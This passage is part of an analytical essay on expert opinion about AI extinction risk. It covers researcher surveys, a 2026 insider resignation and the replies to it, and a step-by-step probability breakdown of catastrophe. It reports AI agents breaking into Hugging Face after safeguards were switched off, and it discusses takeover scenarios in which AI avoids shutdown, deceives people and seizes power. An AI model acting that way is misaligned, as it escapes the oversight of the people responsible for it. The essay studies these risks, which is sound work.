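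Many of the respondents who gave these numbers were optimists. On the general question, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad one. These views are consistent, since a person can think that AI will probably cure a lot of diseases and also that it has a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster. Researchers' optimism is therefore not evidence that they are unworried.

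The same survey gives some support to the argument that judging the risk requires expertise. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Brooks had said much the same in 2014. Yet the typical respondent in this survey also gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both views could be right if the public fears the wrong thing, such as a robot that becomes conscious and hates us, while researchers worry about systems that pursue badly chosen goals. When Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's version of the worry about badly chosen goals, 54 percent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work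 on today than other problems in AI.

The concern predates the excitement over ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent. Etzioni wrote that same year that few experts saw a threat, but he had not asked this question, and the answers AI Impacts received didn't support him. The mean probability fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023.

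Grace and colleagues list several less alarming surveys from those years. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36 percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. A year later, 72 percent of 216 computer science professors described themselves as somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. None of these results suggests that the field is panicking, but the linguists' answers do suggest unease, because a third of the people who build a technology don't normally think it could plausibly do as much damage as a nuclear war.

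### How much the wording matters

The second row of the table contains a mistake in probability. The median for AI destroying humanity because people can't control it was 10 percent, but the median for AI destroying humanity for any reason was 5 percent. The first event is a case of the second, so it can't be more likely. No individual contradicted himself, because each question went to different people. But the groups were large and random, and the same gap had appeared in 2022, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The words "human inability to control" probably made the disaster easier to believe in by suggesting how it would happen.

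The answer format also mattered. When respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, they gave the worst one 9 percent on average. When the same people answered a question about extinction or disempowerment alone, the averages ranged from 14 to 19 percent. If anything, one would expect the five-outcome question to produce the higher number, because respondents had to assume that the powerful machines already exist.

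Small changes of wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events for comparison.

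Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would change their estimates nearly so much, partly because those who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers. But someone can think about AI for years without comparing her 5 percent with the odds of being struck by lightning, and we don't know what she would say if she did. The medians are good evidence that many researchers don't regard the danger as negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 or 15.

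### Who answers

People who are worried about AI may be more willing to fill in surveys about its future, and such selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience an adapted version of the first extinction question before the event began. The audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers, and its median fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent. The organisers had changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample of any population.

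Grace and colleagues did much more to avoid this problem. Besides keeping the invitation vague, they checked whether different groups of researchers had responded at different rates, and found that most had not. They couldn't check what the 85 percent who didn't respond think. In the worst case, all of those researchers would have put the risk below 10 percent. The roughly 1,200 respondents who gave at least 10 percent to whichever extinction question they received would then be about 7 percent of everyone the invitation reached. The survey therefore can't rule out that most AI researchers think the danger is small. But even on this very unrealistic assumption, the critic has to explain why more than a thousand people with recent papers at the best venues in the field put the risk at 10 percent or higher.

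### Does knowledge cause concern?

Researchers may disagree this much because some of them know something the others don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics.

The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent agreed that AI that can outperform humans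 is too far away to be worth worrying about. But 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so quite a few people must have thought the risks were both overstated and worth researchers' concern.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. For example, 41 percent of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew it well or fairly well.

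Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, the unworried specialists are the people who need to learn more, contrary to the expertise argument. The evidence for this is thin. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect one. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The sample also included a handful of AI safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. They could have produced much of such a small correlation.

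Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried about AI read more about it. Knowing the vocabulary of a subject often goes with believing in it. People who can say what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern to Field's and gave a similar warning. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it, but the first group may have thought more about it because they were already worried.

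In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages: Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong objectives, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. If sceptics are calm because they lack knowledge, the first three passages should have made them more concerned. Respondents did become very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

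This is weak evidence against the simplest version of Field's explanation, that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument. The passages took less than five minutes to read, which is too short to learn a field, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. A proper test would follow researchers for years, or randomly assign some of them to a long course on AI safety, and see whether their estimates changed.

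Even so, Field's results count against treating "AI expert" as a single qualification. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning methods, and the least worried knew less about the arguments that AI is dangerous. Each group would be partly right to call the other ignorant. A sceptic who has never heard the usual reply to "just turn it off" hasn't rejected that reply, but he may still be right that today's methods won't produce the kind of agent it describes.

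### Newer surveys

AI Impacts' figures from 2023 are old for this field. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. In November 2026, researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The models' answers hardly count as a second opinion, because the models learned from what people have written.

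A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024, in what it thinks is the largest such survey yet. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they say treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent, and 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of her *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

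This repeats Etzioni's mistake, with worries in place of dates. A person's biggest worry doesn't show how likely she thinks other outcomes are. She might name fraud because it happens every day and still put extinction at 10 percent. In the same table, 4.5 percent named bias and 4 percent named privacy, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are unconcerned about either. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which Karanam herself mentions as a reason the 3 percent doesn't tell the full story. The answers do show that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thoughts as it dominates headlines. Selection is a problem here too, since the team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent.

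Two surveys since then have asked about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The experts thought that if organisations and governments carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5 percent. But a catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That includes extinction, but also a very bad year for cyberattacks or a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did over $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies.

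In the most recent poll, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Romanian for "Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-run effects to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same poll, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is weak evidence that alarm has grown since 2023, when only 35 percent of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress, because the questions were different and the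 2026 sample was small. "Plausible" is also vague, and can mean anything from one in a hundred to nine in ten.

### What a count of opinions can settle

Surveys are the right way to test the claim that specialists see little danger, and they show that it is false as a general claim. Most of the specialists who answered do think catastrophe unlikely, but that gives the claim little support, because people can think an event unlikely and still take the danger seriously, as most people who buy fire insurance do.

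We can't use the same method to settle how dangerous AI is. Averaging many guesses works when one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. But AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same news, so they may well all be wrong in the same direction. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Forecasting tournaments try to make up for that by scoring people's predictions, but for now nobody can score a prediction about extinction.

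A single percentage also leaves out the assumptions behind it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly global AI catastrophe about five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Two researchers who answer 2 percent and 10 percent may therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be and disagree only about how soon someone will build it.

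The member of parliament who read Bostrom's book put the chance of extinction this century at 10 percent. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers nearly the same question, about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, 41 percent answered 10 percent or higher. If she deferred to the median researcher, she would lower her estimate to 5 percent, and few precautions are likely to be worth taking at 10 percent but not at 5.

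## What happens to the argument when the warning comes from inside AI companies?

A survey gives every researcher's answer the same weight, but in September 2026 the public heard mostly from a few people at the companies building the most advanced AI, and several of them thought it might kill everyone. Peter Bentley had complained in 2018 that the debate seldom included the people who build and test AI every day. Now it did, and the people raising the alarm were the ones telling everyone to trust the experts. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are giving this warning. Sanders appealed to expertise as Bentley had, but reached the opposite conclusion. Both appeals have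 the same problem, which is that experts disagree. Yann LeCun, for example, is also an expert and does not share the alarm.

### The resignation and the replies

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, as Prospect recalls. Jacob Coxon was far less eminent. He was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and had about three years of research experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, only four months of it at Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he had helped to build the kind of system he was warning about.

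Coxon announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. In a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied less than an hour and a half after that post and said Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a later post, quoted in Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026), he said that he considers the risk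 from present models low and is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that this might be only a few years away. He added that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. On 9 September Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

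Derbyshire might have been less startled if she had known that nearly half of Katja Grace's respondents in 2023 put extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than theirs because it covers only extinction and only the next ten years, but it isn't eccentric. Hinton's agreement also adds less than it seems to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that he had already been estimating the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He also left Google three years ago, so he was presumably relying on general arguments rather than on anything he had seen in an unreleased model.

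Marks's remark about seniority is the hardest one to reconcile with the expertise argument. Rodney Brooks thought people feared AI because they misunderstood it, in which case the fear should fade as they learn more. Marks instead described more worry among senior staff. But he gave no figures, and the difference could have arisen without anyone changing their mind. People who were worried about AI founded Anthropic, and early employees often become senior ones, so the senior staff there may have been more worried from the start. Someone could test this by asking employees to estimate the risk when they join and again a few years later.

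### Do the people building AI believe it?

Coxon's statement about what "the people building AI" believe is partly a report about his colleagues, so other employees can confirm or contradict it, and many confirmed it. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet, and that his job had been to think about how to stop it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. The New York Times saw messages in an Anthropic company chat, including one that read "It's what we've all been saying", and a dozen employees of several companies described similar conversations to the paper. The Straits Times carried the report as *Inside the snowballing conversations at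 AI companies about a doomsday*.

Others disagreed. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". The Albanian news site Mesazhi relayed the interviews in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin* (roughly, "Not all AI workers believe AI could wipe out humanity"). A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

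Fraser is right, but a danger can be well above 10 percent without being inevitable. The former colleague's complaint is harder to answer. Coxon mentioned agents that create and use biological weapons but didn't explain how they would do it. In a television interview quoted in NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*, he called the idea of an alien mind "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario". That may honestly describe how he feels, but it gives listeners no claim to check. Andrew Ng asked for a mechanism in 2023, and three years later Coxon, who had worked at two of the leading companies, still didn't supply one.

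The laughter is weaker evidence of disbelief than it sounds, because someone who finds a warning stale may still agree with it. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded an AI safety research company, told the BBC that people were joking partly because the warnings were so old. He said AI employees had not woken up the week before and suddenly thought that AI was going to kill everyone. He considered experts' views more nuanced than the public debate, and pointed to concrete problems such as users or hackers getting round a model's safety restrictions.

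Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, gives some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more, a number he finds absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented.

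So Coxon's claim is true of many of the people building AI, but not all of them. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. That is far more people than any journalist interviewed, though someone can want a slower pace without expecting extinction.

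AI Impacts also published its December 2024 survey in September 2026. The 1,489 researchers who answered its question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a mean probability of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent, according to SMARTmania. In 2023 the medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the respondents may not be representative. But they answered 21 months before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused their concern.

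### The wrong kind of expert

Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. He wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change", as quoted in Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*. The serious argument in the joke is that working on a machine doesn't qualify someone to judge what it will do to the world, which is nearly the opposite of the argument Brooks used against Hawking.

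Delangue is right about air conditioners, but a homeowner who distrusts her technician's view of the climate can ask a climatologist, who has more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Delangue also runs an AI company, so by his own comparison he is no more credible than Coxon on this question.

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, is more specific about what Coxon doesn't know. Coxon had cited attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons". In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) answers that Coxon is an expert on neither, "nor, for that matter, on extinction". Cantrill doesn't expect the public to master these subjects. He thinks people must trust specialists to some degree, so specialists owe them restraint, and whoever makes an extraordinary claim has to provide the evidence. He also worries that when enough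 experts are frightened, people start to treat their number as evidence. This good warning also applies to surveys of researchers.

Cantrill then offers a rebuttal from what he calls his own narrow field. He argues that engineering takes more than intelligence because somebody has to act in the physical world, and robots can't yet do what the extinction scenarios require. He adds that AI has only as much power over physical things as people allow it. His experience is relevant here, since people who have never built hardware tend to underestimate how long it takes. But an AI without a body might get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them, and a computer engineer has no special insight into how often that would work. His argument is therefore stronger against a catastrophe by 2030 than against one at any time.

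Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both acting in good faith, but that journalists didn't question them hard enough. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, which anyone could have read about. Ball says he could have improvised that answer himself. Nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number, which Ball thinks had no basis. Ball also notes that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are equally unimpressed by the forecast from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

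These examples show that AI experts can be unreliable outside their own subject, but showing that they are less reliable than other people would require comparing their records. Ball's claim could still be partly right. People who think superintelligence is impossible seldom apply to a company that is trying to build it, and those who join work among colleagues who take its possibility for granted. But that would distort hopes as well as fears, and it would also apply to the insiders who laughed at the BBC's questions. Ball does seem to accept technical expertise from people outside AI companies, since he relies on a computer scientist, Melanie Mitchell, to explain what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. She pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet.

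In a remark quoted by Prospect, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says reporters listen in awe to people from the industry, whether they promise paradise or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". She thinks countering the power of technology companies will take "many different kinds of expertise". She had made the point more generally that February in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), the slides for a lecture in which she urged humanities scholars to "resist hierarchies of knowledge".

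Bender's complaint is about who gets asked. The BBC's interviews with sceptics would not satisfy her, because those sceptics also came from AI companies. Her view is also quite different from that of Brooks, who would have narrowed the conversation to people who work in AI. If Bender is right, the news gave Hubinger's 10 percent estimate more authority than it should have had, but that doesn't mean the estimate is too high. More varied guests might make a discussion better informed without making it less worrying.

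### What insiders can see

People who defend the insiders usually reply that insiders know things the rest of us don't. Axios had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. It argued that it would be reckless not to take these people seriously, since they see models that the public hasn't seen. But it conceded in the same article that the warnings are vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon wasn't revealing any non-public information about the companies' practices.

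Working at an AI company gives someone better evidence for some claims than for others. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing his own team's work, and hardly anyone is better placed to know. His statement that AI is improving itself faster than the company expected also draws on things he can observe and outsiders mostly can't. But his 10 percent estimate concerns a system that he hasn't seen either, and readers can reject it and still be troubled by the lack of a plan.

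Some insiders also say that recent evidence changed their minds, which is more informative than repeating a fear they have had for years. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its non-profit parent that same week. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, quotes him as saying that he "now" sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders still can't check what persuaded him, so the sensible response is to ask the companies to show it to someone independent. According to Mesazhi, more than 100 people who work in AI had signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the developers.

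Some of those who spoke out gave up money. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares because he refused to sign an agreement that would have limited what he could say about the company, according to NDTV. OpenAI had dismissed him over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, though saying this is easier than doing it. Speaking out can also bring rewards, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Still, someone who gives up a large sum to say something probably believes it. Ball already granted that they are sincere,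 but this doesn't show that they are right, since people have made enormous sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Hawking's critics and Hinton

Suppose someone dismissed Stephen Hawking's warning in 2014 because he was a physicist who had never built an AI system. Hinton has spent decades building them and has a Nobel Prize for it, so that objection doesn't apply to him, and the critic has to give his opinion some weight. The critic might still end up undecided, because LeCun has similar credentials and thinks Hinton is wrong. But someone who is undecided about whether AI will kill everyone has no grounds for telling other people to relax, as Brooks did.

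The critic can avoid this conclusion by saying that Hinton lacks some other kind of expertise. Delangue and Cantrill argued this way against Coxon, and so did the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks most of the worried insiders know very little about the areas where they imagine extinction would start, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. This is a reasonable answer, but it means Brooks picked the wrong objection when he complained that Hawking didn't work in AI, because working in AI would not have qualified Hawking. The new requirement also applies to people who aren't worried, since Brooks, Ng and LeCun are no more experts on bioweapons or extinction than Coxon is.

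## Which fields of knowledge does a claim about extinction draw on?

Probably nobody is an expert on extinction from AI, including people who work in AI, such as Coxon and LeCun. Judging whether AI will kill everyone requires knowledge that no single university department covers: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will do what their makers want, how a machine could gain power over people who are trying to stop it, and what it takes to kill more than eight billion people, some of whom live on remote islands.

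### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes what goes wrong when experts judge questions in another field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and concluded that it didn't work. People listened to Pauling because he was a brilliant chemist, but that didn't make him a good judge of medical treatments.

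Some questions belong to several fields, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. A geologist who answers it confidently on the basis of geology alone is trespassing. Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good excuse. Whether AI will kill everyone is also a hybridized question.

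Ballantyne considers several excuses for trespassing and thinks they rarely work. A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as astronomers say of astrology, but she usually doesn't know the field well enough to tell. She might say that her own field's evidence settles the matter, but that makes it hard to explain why people still disagree. Or she might say that her skills carry over. Ballantyne cites a study in which experimenters told schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of them gave a number. One boy answered 36 and explained that he only had to add. Adults with doctorates can also apply a familiar method to a question it doesn't fit, and the mistake is hard for them to notice because the method has always worked before.

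A computer scientist can still discuss bioweapons, since Ballantyne objects to confident opinions in other people's fields, not to investigating those fields. He also lets experts make conditional claims. A computer scientist can say that if a pathogen of a certain kind is possible, a future model could help someone design it, and leave biologists to judge whether it is possible. Better still, she can work with a biologist. Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and that perhaps they should "never trespass alone".

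In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith took Ballantyne to be telling people to stay within their own fields, and asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That reading is unfair to Ballantyne, but the question is a good one. Machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers could each claim AI risk as their territory and treat everyone else as intruders. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are also more lenient than Ballantyne. They argue that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously. Under that rule, a physicist could reasonably have an opinion after studying the research on AI safety and talking to the people who do it, but not if they made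 one up during an interview.

### Contributing and conversing

Someone can learn a lot from biologists without becoming one. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which lets people contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which only lets them talk competently with those who do. They based the distinction on their own work. A sociologist who studies physicists has to learn enough physics to hold an interesting conversation but rarely does any.

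Collins and Evans take their main example from Cumbria in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills and government scientists had to work out how to manage the sheep. Local farmers knew a great deal about the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaves on the fells, and they had farmed beside a nuclear plant for decades, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans think the farmers had contributory expertise despite having no certificates, and in some respects had more of it than the scientists.

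The farmers were a second small group of specialists, so this was not a victory for public opinion over science. Collins and Evans illustrate the point with a thought experiment in which London financiers buy the farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had an owner's right to a say in what happened, but would have known nothing about sheep.

Collins and Evans count scientists who speak outside their own specialty as members of the public. By that standard, Hawking was a member of the public when he talked about AI in 2014, and Hinton is one when he talks about plagues. Collins and Evans also observe that scientists just outside a specialty tend to be more certain of its conclusions than the specialists are, because they learn them from summaries that leave out the arguments. An AI researcher might therefore feel surer than a biologist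 about what an engineered virus could do.

To combine two fields, only one side has to be able to talk to the other. The government scientists could have learned from the farmers without the farmers learning any radiation science. Similarly, someone could assess the risk of extinction without being able to train a language model, grow a virus or plan a war, as long as she could talk competently with the people who do each of these things and they confirmed that she had understood them. The member of parliament who has read Bostrom's book cannot yet do this, but AIDS activists in San Francisco did something similar. They learned the language of medical research, and the scientists then let them into the discussion about how to test treatments.

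### The steps and their arithmetic

Breaking the claim into steps shows which specialists such a person would have to talk to. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is conditional on the events in all the rows above it.

| Step | Question | Main fields | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will developers build systems powerful enough to be dangerous? | Machine learning | 0.8 |
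| Unintended aims | Will some of those systems pursue aims that nobody intended? | Alignment research | 0.3 |
| Gaining power | Will they gain power that people can't take back? | Security, economics, politics | 0.2 |
| Killing everyone | Will they then kill every human? | Biology, nuclear strategy, the study of war | 0.1 |

Even the two technical steps may need different people, since many of the AI researchers Field surveyed didn't know the basic ideas of alignment research.

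Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0048, or 0.48 percent. Suppose a second person accepts everything in the table except the last number, which she puts at 0.5. Her answer is 2.4 percent, five times as high. These two people agree completely about AI, and if anyone can settle their disagreement, it will be people who study disease and war.

Better knowledge of AI might change the estimate surprisingly little. If developers built the dangerous systems tomorrow, the probability of their being built would rise from 0.8 to 1, but the total would rise only from 0.48 to 0.6 percent, because 0.8 is already close to 1. Evidence that such systems are very unlikely could change the total much more, since the probabilities are multiplied together and a single tiny one makes the result tiny.

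Without the last step, the product is 4.8 percent, which is the chance that AI takes power permanently, whether or not it kills anyone. Grace and colleagues' survey combined this outcome with extinction, so a respondent could answer 5 percent without having any opinion on whether a machine could kill everyone.

Killing everyone is a separate step because even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. A few researchers have begun to study this for particular weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. For instance, the break-in at Hugging Face by agents is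 evidence about unintended aims and computer security, but not about whether humanity could survive a plague.

The fields are hard to keep apart because each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A biologist asked how likely a pathogen is to kill every human will probably think of natural diseases or terrorists and give a very small number. But the last row is about a world in which a dangerously capable system with its own aims has already gained power that people can't take back. Her number should be higher for that world, but it is hard to know how much higher, because she knows a lot about pathogens and nothing special about this attacker. An AI researcher has the reverse problem of knowing more about the attacker than about pathogens. Ballantyne describes the same difficulty in philosophy, where people who retreated to a narrow, seemingly pure philosophical question about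 free will found that psychological experiments bore on that too.

Long chains can also bias the answer downwards. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies out to a little under 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning at 75 percent, and he won. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that Silver had been picturing the Trump of 2015 in the later stages, instead of a Trump who had already beaten expectations four times. People make the same mistake about AI if they picture today's chatbots when they estimate whether a superintelligence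 could gain power.

People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80 percent will give any ten-step story a chance of 11 percent at most, however likely it is. With 95 percent for each step, the answer would be 60 percent. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse, failures inside organisations and competition between developers as separate ways for AI to cause one. If a group used a perfectly obedient system to make a pathogen, the step about unintended aims would not apply. The 0.48 percent is therefore the risk from one kind of disaster, and the total risk is at least that high.

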